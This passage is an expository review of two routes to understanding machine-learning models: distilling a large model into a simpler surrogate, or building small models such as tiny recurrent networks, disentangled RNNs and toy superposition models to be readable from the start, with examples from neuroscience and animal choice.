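# Understanding through a second model: compressing a large model into a simpler one, or building small models to be understood from the start

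## The two routes and the terms they need

Machine-learning models learn to predict from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. Many of the most accurate models are so large that even their builders cannot say how they reach a given prediction. Interpretability is the field that tries to make them understandable. One way is to restrict a model from the start so that it is small or regular enough for a person to read. Another is to train a large model to be as accurate as possible, then fit a simpler model to its outputs and read the simpler one. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, the brain and human choice.

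### What a trained network is

Most of the large models in question are neural networks. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, describes the basic kind. Simple units stand in layers. The first layer holds the features of the case at hand (the votes of a politician, say, or the readings of a patient), the last layer holds the prediction, and one or more "hidden" layers lie between them. Each unit has an activation, which is just a number. To compute it, unit $i$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds them up together with a constant of its own, the bias $\theta_i$, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

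$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-net_i}}, \qquad net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i$$

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. During training, an algorithm rather than a person sets their values. It compares the network's predictions with the right answers on a set of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats.

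A very small network is easy to read. Craven gives an example with five yes/no inputs, a single output unit and no hidden layer. The inputs have weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds the weights of the inputs that hold to a bias of −9, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds zero. Three rules describe it completely: the output is "yes" if inputs 1, 2 and 3 all hold, if 1 and 2 hold and 5 does not, or if 1 and 3 hold and 5 does not. A reader can check these rules by hand and see that the fourth input has no effect, since its weight is 0.

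Ordinary networks are hard to read in this way, only partly because they have so many parameters. Hidden units combine several inputs at once, so the effect of one input on the prediction can grow, vanish or change sign depending on the others. A hidden unit also does not usually represent anything a specialist would recognise. A meaningful feature tends to appear as a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns; Craven, like most of the literature, calls this a distributed representation. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, add that the middle layers are the hardest to interpret. One can see what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and what effect a unit in the last one has, but the causes and effects of units in between run through other units that are just as obscure. They also point out that a network's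 predictions may depend on a very large number of weak regularities in the training data, and that nothing in the network distinguishes the real ones from accidents of the sample.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it. They also have a complete description of the trained network, because they can inspect every weight and activation, but at the time they could not explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since traced how some parts of some networks work, but both routes still start from the gap between having a description of a network and understanding it.

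### What counts as understanding

"Understand" has several meanings here. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), whose terms later work still uses, separates transparency of the whole model (simulatability), of its individual components (decomposability) and of the algorithm that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a prediction, meets this standard if it is shallow, so the 2026 experiments cap tree depth. Decomposability requires only that a person can analyse each input, weight or component by itself.

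In practice, a person can have one of these without the other. Someone who has used a model for years may predict its outputs quite well without knowing which part does what. A researcher may isolate a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one task, and still be unable to predict what the whole network will do with a new input.

Openness alone is too weak a standard for understanding. The 2026 paper also counts a model as transparent when its mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, so any network passes once its weights are public. The missing requirement seems to be brevity. Lillicrap and Kording argue that people have so far only understood compact things. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where after any small number of rules the remaining ones still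 carry a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition and most of what brains do to resemble Go, because the world is full of particulars that no general rule implies. This is a conjecture, supported mainly by the failure of attempts to date, but it points to the risk in both routes, because a readable model can only succeed on a problem, or part of a problem, that has a short description.

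### The two routes as procedures

On the first route the researcher chooses a class of models that people can read: shallow trees, formulas with few terms, very small networks. The researcher then fits a member of that class to data and reads the result. Such a model is readable from the start, in the sense that its size, form or training keeps it understandable without the help of a second model. (A toy model is an extreme case, a deliberately small model of a simplified problem, which its builder can follow in every detail.)

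Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, shows how little separates this from ordinary machine learning. In both cases an analyst searches a class of functions for the one that best fits the data. Machine learning uses large, flexible classes, while economists begin with small ones that have a meaning built in. Her example is the sure payment that a person would accept in place of a lottery. One classic model predicts it as

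$$\Big(\sum_i p_i\, z_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

where the lottery pays prize $z_i$ with probability $p_i$, and the only thing to learn from the data is the number $\alpha$, which measures the person's attitude to risk. Take an even chance of $100 or nothing. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives $50, the average winnings; with $\alpha = 0.5$ it gives $25, the valuation of a cautious person. A reader can do this in the head, so the model is about as simulatable as a model can be. The price is that the formula leaves no room for people who misjudge probabilities. If real people do misjudge them, no value of $\alpha$ will make the fit perfect. A neural network with enough data could pick up that habit, because it has more capacity (the range of functions a model can represent, which usually grows with the number of parameters), but there would be no $\alpha$ to read off at the end.

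In the second route, the researcher first fits the most accurate model available, whether or not it is readable. This model is called here the large model, or teacher. The researcher then gives the teacher chosen inputs, called queries, and records its outputs. Next, the researcher chooses a model from a readable class and fits it to the recorded outputs. This second model is the explaining model, or student, and it is the one the researcher reads. Much of the literature calls the student a surrogate. Training one model to reproduce the outputs of another is generally called distillation.

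Write $\mathcal G$ for the readable class, $g$ for a model in it, $y$ for the outcomes in the data, $f$ for the large model, and $\ell$ for a measure of how far apart two answers are. The routes then solve these two problems:

$$\text{Route one:}\qquad \min_{g \in \mathcal G}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Route two:}\qquad \min_{g \in \mathcal G}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(g(x_j),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

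Both lines use the same readable class and differ only in the target, which is $y$ in the first and $f(x)$ in the second. This matters in practice for two reasons. The first line is limited to the $n$ cases in the available data, whereas in the second the researcher can make $m$ as large as computing time allows and choose the most informative queries. Outcomes are also noisy, since two patients with identical records may fare differently, while a large model that makes no random choices always returns the same output for the same input.

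*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines the second objective precisely for models that sort cases into classes. The student's error is the probability that $g(x) \neq f(x)$ when $x$ is drawn from a given distribution of inputs. The error depends on that distribution, since a student may agree with its teacher on nearly all everyday inputs but on few of the unusual ones.

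### Accuracy and fidelity

Each objective has its own measure. Accuracy is how well a model's outputs match the data or the world. Fidelity is how well the explaining model's outputs match those of the large model. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik measured both on cases held back from training. Accuracy was the percentage of cases that a model classified correctly, and fidelity was the percentage on which the extracted tree and the network gave the same class.

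A student with high fidelity to an accurate large model must be fairly accurate itself. If the large model is right on 95% of cases and the student agrees with it on 98%, the student must be right on at least 93%. High accuracy in both models is a much weaker guarantee of fidelity, since two models that are each right on 90% of cases can still disagree on 20% of them if they make their errors on different cases.

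One of Craven and Shavlik's results shows the difference. The task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA near which the copying of a gene begins, in 468 examples. The network was right on 90.6% of the test cases and the tree on 87.6%, but the tree agreed with the network on only 85.7%, less often than it was right. Since there are only two possible classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so of about 67 disagreements, the network was right in roughly 41 and the tree in roughly 26.

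### A short history of distillation

Distillation was first used to explain networks, then to make them smaller and faster to run, and later to explain them again. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers tried to describe trained networks by searching through candidate if-then rules. As Craven notes, $n$ yes/no features allow $3^n$ such rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik replaced the search with learning by fitting a decision tree to a network's answers to queries. In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described what they called model compression, which was meant to reduce the size of models and the computation they need. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, reports that the 2006 work passed unlabelled data through a large collection of models, recorded the scores and trained one small network on them. The small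 network was often just as accurate with a thousandth of the parameters.

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who also wanted models that needed little computation to serve many users. They proposed treating a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which a model of a very different form can learn. They also pointed out that the outputs contain more than the correct answer. A network that reads handwritten digits may give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which other digits each 2 resembles, but they are so small that they barely affect an ordinary training objective. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the scores from which the network computes its probabilities by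 a "temperature" $T$, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 20$, the one-in-a-million alternative rises to about half the probability of the correct digit, which is large enough for the student to learn from.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when they trained it on the labels alone and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's softened outputs. They took none of the usual precautions against overfitting in the run that made 146 errors, so the comparison does not prove that closing the gap required the large network. The smaller network was no easier to understand, since it had two hidden layers of 800 units each and more than a million weights.

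Frosst and Hinton again used the method for explanation. On the same digits, their network reached 99.21% accuracy, a decision tree they trained directly on the labels reached 94.45%, and a tree they trained using the network reached 96.76%. They describe the tree as reproducing the network's input-output function while working "in a completely different way". Even perfect fidelity would therefore not establish faithfulness, which requires the tree to describe the computation that the network performs.

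### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Someone may read an explaining model to learn about the large model, or about the part of the world that the large model predicts. Craven lists both among the reasons for wanting comprehensible models. The first is "validation", where a user who must decide whether to trust a system, for instance in medical diagnosis, needs to know how it reaches its decisions. The second is "discovery", where a scientist hopes the system has found relationships in the data that nobody had noticed.

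The same explaining model can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. Suppose a network diagnoses disease from scans and relies partly on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner. An explaining model used for validation has to include the mark, because the user needs to know that the network relies on it. For a scientist studying the disease, the mark is irrelevant, and a student model that omits it is better. Similarly, Craven and Shavlik's tree was right and the network wrong on about 26 promoters. The tree's answers there are errors as a description of the network but correct as statements about DNA.

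When the goal is to explain the large model, the first test is fidelity. The simpler model has to match the large model's mistakes as well as its successes, on whatever inputs people will actually give it. When the goal is to explain the world, the simpler model should be tested on new data, and fidelity is only a means to that goal. Accuracy may not be enough either. Liang points out that a model that identifies the causes of economic development is more valuable than one that only forecasts which countries will escape poverty, because governments can act on what it finds.

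Published methods sometimes mix the two. Hinton and colleagues found that distillation worked better when they added a second term to the objective that rewards the student for matching the true labels. They explain that the student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, so it helps if it errs towards the correct answer. This makes sense if the goal is good predictions, but it distorts the student as a guide to what the teacher does, because it pulls the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. Frosst and Hinton likewise trained their digit tree on a blend of true labels and network outputs, and they proposed to use the tree in place of the network. Their clearest finding from reading a tree came from the board game Connect Four. The tree's first split separates games with pieces along the edges from games with pieces in the centre, and they take this as a fact about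 the game rather than about the network.

On the first route, there is no large model to explain. The researcher reads the same model that makes the predictions, so fidelity is not an issue. The open question is how much of the world such a small model can capture.

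## The case for small models built to be understood

Researchers who deliberately build small models accept that these models leave out much of the world. But they say people can directly read the model that makes the predictions, and can use it to check methods of analysis against a known answer. Some also argue that a model far larger than its problem does little to help people understand the problem.

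### Nothing between the reader and the model

A small model built to be understood can be read directly, with no separate student model trained to imitate it, so nobody has to worry that the student differs from its teacher. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives this as a reason to use only readable models for decisions such as bail and parole.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, is a famous example of what a readable model can offer. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an article in The Transmitter, a news site for neuroscientists, notes that the model has four variables and a handful of parameters. One variable is the cell's voltage, and the other three describe how far the channels in its membrane are open. The article contrasts this model with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language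 models, which learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits but did not uncover the laws that govern them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair in the small model's favour. Hodgkin and Huxley chose their variables after long experimental work on nerve fibres, so their equations partly reflect what they already understood. The harder test for the first route is whether researchers can learn something from a small model that they did not put into it.

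### Checking methods where the answer is known

A small model can also serve as a test bed for tools meant to study real brains. The neuroscientist Marcus Ghosh makes this argument in *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter defending models with as few as two or three neurons. Researchers can check whether a tool gives the right answer on a toy model because they know how the model works. They can't do this with a large artificial network, even though they can observe and alter every connection in it, because nobody knows how it works. If a method fails on a toy model, Ghosh argues, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish in a bigger network.

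His example concerns lesions, in which a researcher silences part of a network to find out what that part does. One group used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or one connection at a time does not accurately show how the network works. Suppose, for instance, that an output switches on when either of two neurons is active, and both neurons respond to the same signal. Silencing either neuron alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time concludes that neither matters. The researcher has to silence both at once to see that the output depends on them. The group proposed a method for silencing different combinations of parts, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

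That last step shows that a method used on a tiny network can also be applied to a huge one, but not that its results there are right, because there is no known answer to compare them with. Some methods only work on small networks. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of toy-model experiments, points out that researchers can sometimes list every possible subcircuit of a toy model and modify each one. A network with 10 parts has 1,024 combinations of parts, which a computer can check in moments, but a network with 100 parts has about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check.

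### A map as large as the kingdom

Ghosh's best-known argument comes from a short parable by Jorge Luis Borges, in which map makers draw a map so detailed that it is as large as their kingdom, making it perfectly accurate but of no practical use. Ghosh fears that neuroscience is making the same mistake. Artificial networks grew from 60,000 parameters in 1998 to 70 billion in 2024, while many experiments on decisions still use very simple tasks, such as having an animal or a person pull one of two levers. He singles out Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human choices in such experiments. By his estimate, it has about 10 million times as many connections as a roundworm and 1,000 times as many as a fruit fly, though both animals make decisions and learn from rewards.

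The comparison is rough, as Ghosh says, because a living circuit has many adjustable properties besides its connections. It also depends on what the kingdom stands for. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so Centaur is small as a map of the brain and oversized only as a map of behaviour in a two-lever task. The parable is therefore a stronger objection to offering the large model itself as the explanation than to using its answers to build a smaller model.

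A simple model leaves out details, so its builder needs some reason to think they don't matter. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that surprisingly few biological details shape the algorithms a brain learns. Those that do include limits on energy and space, and the fact that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. They report that a simple network that has to solve a task under these constraints can predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons.

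### Networks of one to four units

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) is the fullest test of a small network as a scientific model. It studies how animals and people learn from rewards. To address the usual trade-off between accuracy and readability, it keeps the neural network but makes it very small, often with just one to four units.

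In reversal learning, the simplest task Ji-An and colleagues used, the subject chooses between two actions. For the monkeys in the study, one action was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning at some point in each block. In the two-stage task, each action leads to one of two states, usually the same one, and the state determines the chance of a reward. A harder version, the transition-reversal task, also changes which state each action usually leads to. The study also included three tasks for people, with more actions or with rewards that drift over time. It used eight existing datasets in all.

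| Task | Subjects | Network size that predicted best, or as well as the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys; 10 mice | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats; 10 mice | 2 units |
| Transition-reversal two-stage | 17 mice | 4 units |
| Three-armed reversal learning | 1,010 people | 5–20 units |
| Four-armed drifting bandit | 918 people | 5–20 units |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 5–20 units |

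Psychologists normally model such choices with hand-written rules. A standard one keeps a value $Q$ for each action and, after a reward $r$, moves the value of the chosen action part of the way towards it:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If $Q$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.65 and no reward lowers it to 0.35. This rule is model-free because it tracks the rewards from each action without representing how the task works. Model-based rules also use knowledge of which action leads to which state, and Bayesian rules compute the probability that a given option is currently better. For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues implemented more than 30 models from these three families for comparison.

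A recurrent network has the same inputs and outputs. It is a network that carries an internal state from one trial to the next. After each trial it receives the last action, state and reward, updates its state, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Each unit in their networks updates its activity $h$ like this:

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,n_t + z_t\,h_{t-1}$$

Here $n_t$ is a proposed new activity and $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old activity to keep. If $n_t$ were always the reward and $z_t$ always $1-\alpha$, this would be exactly the hand-written rule above. In the network, both depend on the latest trial and the current activity of all the units, through weights learned in training. The network can therefore reproduce the hand-written rule or depart from it.

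This flexibility requires more parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80, compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model, and a model with more parameters can fit noise in the data. Ji-An and colleagues guarded against this with nested cross-validation. They divided each animal's trials into ten parts and set one aside for the final test. They trained on eight of the other nine and used the remaining one to choose among settings, rotating which of the nine played that role. They then scored the best model on the part they had set aside, and repeated the procedure until every part had served as the final test. Memorising trials could not improve a model's score, because the score came only from choices that had not been used to train or select it.

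The networks predicted choices better than every classical model in all five animal datasets. A network with $d$ units also beat every classical model that tracked $d$ changing quantities, and very small networks did as well as larger ones. In the two simpler animal tasks, most individuals needed only one or two units, and in the transition-reversal task they needed between one and four. The behaviour in these tasks therefore seems to have a short description that a small network can find. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains in accuracy were modest, so what they learned by interpreting the networks is a stronger reason to prefer them.

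### How to read a one-unit network

A one-unit network has a single changing quantity, and Ji-An and colleagues express it as a preference between actions $A_1$ and $A_2$:

$$L = \log\frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

The animal is indifferent at $L = 0$ and picks $A_1$ about 88% of the time at $L = 2$. A trial in reversal learning has only four possible outcomes, because the animal chooses one of two actions and is either rewarded or not. For each outcome, the researchers plot the change in preference, $\Delta L$, against the preference before the trial. The resulting plot, called a phase portrait, shows everything the network can do.

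A simple learning rule produces a straight line:

$$\Delta L = \alpha\,(L^{*} - L)$$

Each line's slope gives the learning rate. The line crosses zero at $L^{*}$, the preference at which the animal would settle if the same event kept repeating. A curved line means the learning rate changes with the strength of the preference. The lines also distinguish the classical families of learners. The lines for a failure of $A_1$ and a success of $A_2$ coincide for a Bayesian learner, which treats the two events alike, but differ for a model-free learner.

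The portrait for one monkey looked mostly model-free. Failures moved the monkey's preference towards indifference, unexpected rewards changed it a lot, and the lines for failure and success did not coincide. But some of the portrait's features appeared in none of the classical models. The lines curved, so the learning rate varied with the preference. So did the monkey's tendency to repeat an action regardless of reward, and rewards favoured one action over the other.

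A two-unit network has two changing quantities, so the researchers draw arrows on a plane instead of lines on a graph. In reversal learning, these arrows revealed an odd kind of forgetting. When an action failed, its value did not drift towards zero, as they had expected, but towards the value of the other action:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_0\,(Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})$$

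Suppose the chosen action has a value of 0.8, the other has a value of 0.2, and $\alpha_0$ is 0.5. After a failure, the chosen action's value falls to 0.5. Ordinary forgetting towards zero at the same rate would reduce it to 0.4. Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to a classical model, which beat versions with ordinary forgetting and performed almost as well as the two-unit network. They also applied a program that searches for short formulas to the network, and it found the same rule. The network led them to a rule that the existing library of models lacked, and they could test that rule without the network.

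In the two-stage task they found what they call reward-induced indifference. When an animal chose an action, landed in the unusual state and got a reward there, the networks for several rats and mice moved towards indifference between the actions, whereas every classical model moved towards one of them. The effect was stronger in animals that did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62. This does not prove that the habit helps the animals, but it makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of the networks.

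To check that their method would not invent such patterns, the researchers also simulated animals that followed known rules and fitted networks to the simulated choices. The best network predicted about as well as the true rule and had the same number of changing quantities. The simulation was the kind of test bed Ghosh argues for, because the right answer was known.

The same method also worked on a network that was not designed to be small, a 48-unit network trained to earn rewards in the two-stage task. Earlier work had taken signs in the behaviour of such networks as evidence of model-based learning. But this network's phase portrait resembled that of a Bayesian learner with one changing quantity, apart from a slight blur from the history of recent trials. The method probably worked because the network's behaviour was simple, even though it had many units.

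### When data are scarce

Tiny networks need far more data than classical models with hand-written rules. Depending on the task, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models. Laboratory animals often complete that many trials, but human volunteers usually do not, and those in these datasets completed only 150 to 200 each.

Ji-An and colleagues solved this by first training a 20-unit teacher network on many subjects at once, with a label identifying the subject who made each choice. They then trained a tiny student network for each subject to match the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the subject's choices alone.

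For one representative mouse in the transition-reversal task, a student needed 350 trials to beat the best classical model with the same number of changing quantities, while tiny networks without a teacher needed 3,000. However, the student indirectly relied on more data than those 350 trials, because its teacher had learned from the other mice as well. The researchers also enlarged the student's training data fourfold by swapping the labels of equivalent actions and states, which may account for part of the gain.

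The final test still compared the student's predictions with the mouse's real choices, so the student was a model of the mouse and the teacher only helped to fit it. Even so, one of the best demonstrations of building small models from the start relies on training them from a larger model when data are scarce. The human results depended on this method, since every student in that part of the work was trained with a teacher.

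In the human data, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best, but a network with 20 units has too many dimensions to draw in a phase portrait. Ji-An and colleagues therefore interpreted student networks with three or four units, approximating each network's updates with a linear formula. They found, for example, that a reward for one option sometimes lowers the value of the options a person did not choose. These small networks still predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of changing quantities, and adding the patterns found in them to the classical models improved those too. Whatever else the larger, more accurate networks learned remains unexplained.

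### Disentangled recurrent networks

Restricting the number of units is a crude way to limit complexity, because a two-unit network can still mix its inputs in complicated ways and the researcher has to choose the number by trial and error. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) instead penalizes the network for the information it uses. The network starts with five internal variables and receives a penalty for each one it uses.

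Every variable has to pass through a bottleneck on its way from one trial to the next. The bottleneck multiplies the variable $z$ by a number $m$ and adds random noise with variance $\sigma$, and training sets both numbers. The penalty measures how far the result is from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single value it works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2z^2 + \sigma - 1 - \ln\sigma\right)$$

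With $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ the penalty is zero, but the output is only noise and nothing gets through. The bottleneck is closed. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, a value of $z = 1$ passes through almost untouched at a cost of about 2.3. Training minimises the sum

$$\text{prediction error} + \beta \times \text{total penalty}$$

so the network opens a bottleneck only if the information improves its predictions enough to pay for it. The researcher sets the price, $\beta$.

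This keeps the number of variables low. To keep them separate as well, Miller and colleagues gave each variable its own small network to compute its update, with further bottlenecks on all of that network's inputs. The open bottlenecks show which variables the model uses and what each one depends on.

They first tried this on simulated animals, with 1,000 sessions of 500 trials each. One simulated animal kept a running value for each of two actions. The trained network used two of its five variables, and each changed only when the animal took the corresponding action. In a second animal, one variable tracked recent rewards regardless of the action, and another adjusted the preference between actions based on the first. The network recovered this structure too, including the one-way link from the first variable to the second. Standard recurrent networks typically spread such processes across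 many units.

They then fitted the networks to the choices of 20 real rats. Human researchers had worked intensively to develop the best hand-written model of this dataset. With a penalty of 0.003, the networks predicted about as well as that model, and with a penalty of 0.001 they did slightly better, matching a standard recurrent network. For one rat, Miller and colleagues show that the network used more variables as the penalty fell. At 0.03, it used a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat actions. At 0.01, it added a second, slower variable that tracked only the tendency to repeat, though the first variable still reflected that tendency. At 0.003, it added a third, much slower variable that changed how the other two learned. The best hand-written model also has a very slow component, but it affects the choice directly and does not change the learning.

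The rat's brain may not work this way. Several mechanisms can produce the same choices, so Miller and colleagues say their method only generates hypotheses, and they call this its most important limitation. They also expect it to need large datasets, perhaps prohibitively large ones for much more complex tasks. Ji-An and colleagues later suggested disentangled networks as an option for behaviour that tiny networks cannot capture. Miller and colleagues had already called for comparing such approaches directly on the same data, which would show whether it is better to limit units or information.

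### A toy model of superposition

Unlike the tiny networks above, which describe real animals, some toy models describe no particular system. Researchers use them to find out how something could happen. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, observe that neuroscience has tended to favour models that are grounded in data and make specific, testable predictions. Researchers have to justify a model without data in another way, usually by using it to explain something puzzling in a system too complicated to study directly.

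One such puzzle is that units in neural networks often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Superposition is their name for a network's practice of storing more features than it has dimensions, and *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* reports that they identified it as a natural way for networks to represent them. A feature here is any property of the input that a network might keep track of. The toy model has to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover the list:

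$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the features, and its transpose $W^{\mathsf T}$ expands them again. The biases $b$ shift the results up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

If a network compresses five features into two dimensions, each feature has an arrow on a plane, and the compressed state is the sum of the arrows of all active features. To recover a feature, the network measures how far this sum points along the feature's arrow. Two arrows at right angles do not interfere, but a plane has room for only two such arrows. The best arrangement for five arrows is to space them evenly, 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. For arrows of length 1, the overlap between neighbours is $\cos 72° = 0.31$, and the overlap between arrows two places apart is $\cos 144° = -0.81$.

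If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the five readings around the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU turns both negative readings into zeros, so the larger overlaps cause no error. A bias of −0.31 removes the two false readings of 0.31 but also lowers the correct one to 0.69. With all the arrows about 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45, the correct reading returns to 1 and the rest stay at zero, so two dimensions can store any one of the five features without error.

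The readings become inaccurate when two features are active together. Two neighbouring features both get readings of 1.45 instead of 1. The errors are much worse for features two places apart. Their arrows largely cancel, so both readings fall to zero, and the inactive feature between them gets a false reading of 0.45.

Whether the pentagon is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. A network that ignores a feature then makes errors roughly in proportion to $p$, while a given pair is active together with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, a single feature is active once in 100 inputs and a given pair once in 10,000.

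The table below gives the average total squared error for on-or-off features under three arrangements. In the first, two features each get their own axis and the network ignores the other three. In the second, four features share the two axes in opposite pairs and the network ignores the fifth. The third is the pentagon, with the longer arrows and the bias of −0.45. The network outputs the average value $p$ for any feature it ignores.

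| Chance that a feature is active | Two features, one per axis | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

When features are common, the network performs best by keeping two of the five and dropping the rest. As features become rarer, it performs best by fitting in four, and then all five.

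This compression makes individual units harder to interpret. All five features contribute to the horizontal coordinate of the compressed state, so no single label fits it. Such a unit is part of the best available solution in the toy model, though a researcher who found one in a large network might suspect noise or poor training. The result also suggests looking for features in directions across several units rather than in single units. The toy model cannot show whether large language models store features this way, but researchers have since investigated that question in the language models themselves.

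### When the task is a toy as well

Critics can reply that tiny networks do well because the tasks are simple. A task in which an animal chooses between two levers leaves out nearly everything that makes behaviour complicated. Ji-An and colleagues themselves expect low complexity in tasks with two actions and a single decision point.

Ghosh accepts the premise but asks whether it is useful to study complex models on toy tasks if toy models are enough for them. Much of neuroscience deliberately uses simple tasks to isolate one element of behaviour, so for that part of the field the objection is no reason to prefer a larger model. This defends the use of small models in current experiments, but it does not show that findings from those experiments carry over to a cat stalking its prey, the kind of behaviour Ghosh says most neuroscientists want to explain.

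Ghosh concedes that some phenomena only appear in larger networks. In deep networks for vision, for example, successive layers seem to represent edges, then shapes, then objects, and a network with three neurons cannot show this. Neuroscientists are also moving to more natural tasks, which toy models would struggle with. For these cases, he says only that models should be as simple as possible, which is a weaker claim than his suggestion that toy models may be all neuroscience needs.

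The simplest adequate model can grow quickly, judging by the human data. The best size was at most 4 units for animals choosing between two options, and between 5 and 20 units for people choosing among a few more. With the three inputs of the animal tasks, the recurrent layer of this type of network has 42 weights and biases with two units and 1,500 with 20.

The neuroscientist Nicolas Rougier launched Braincraft, a competition for models between toy models and large ones in size. Stafford's *The 1,000 neuron challenge* describes how competitors design a model brain that solves a series of simple tasks in a maze. Each model is limited to 1,000 neurons, less than 100 seconds of training and ten attempts in the test. A network of that size is tiny by the standards of modern AI but hundreds of times larger than the networks that Ji-An and colleagues could read from a graph, so even a winning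 entry might need a good deal of analysis before anyone understood it.

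## The case for fitting a large model first and compressing it

When a small model predicts poorly, its builder cannot easily tell whether the model is too simple or the system is too noisy for any model to do better. Some researchers therefore fit a large model first, to find out how much is predictable, and then shrink it until its predictions start to get worse. The final model may be no bigger than one they could have built directly, but they know roughly how much accuracy they lost by shrinking it.

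The main example is a study of the macaque visual system that Cowley, Stan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*. They had already described the work at length in a November 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*.

### How small can an accurate model be?

Neuroscientists have long had a simple model for cells early in the visual system. It lays a single grid of positive and negative weights over the image, adds up the weighted brightness and turns the total into a firing rate. Anyone can see from the grid what the cell responds to. Cowley and colleagues say this model accurately predicts responses in the retina and in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But Cadena, Denfield and colleagues wrote in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019)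 that, after several decades of effort, even the best models predicted V1 responses to natural images quite poorly.

The single grid fails in V4, a later visual area whose cells respond to curves, textures and colours. The best predictions of V4 responses came from networks that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. A neuroscientist gives such a network the image the monkey saw, takes the activity in one of its middle layers, and fits a weighted sum of that activity to each neuron's response. These networks have tens of millions of parameters, so Cowley and colleagues ask whether the field has "simply replaced one complicated system in vivo with another in silico".

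They treat the size of an adequate model as something to measure. If the smallest accurate model of a V4 neuron still needed millions of parameters, researchers might as well give up on following its computation step by step and study only what whole layers do. If it were closer in size to the single grid, they could hope to read it. Building only small models may not show how large an adequate model must be, because a small model may fail just because it had too little training data.

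### Asking a model instead of a monkey

In the V4 experiments, a monkey kept its eyes on a dot while six or eight images appeared one after another, each for a tenth of a second. It earned a drink for each completed trial, and the session ended when it had had enough, after some hours. The team typically showed it about 2,000 different images in one session, with repeats, so 12 million images would take 6,000 sessions. The implanted electrodes can also shift slightly between sessions, so the team could not be certain of recording the same neuron in two different sessions.

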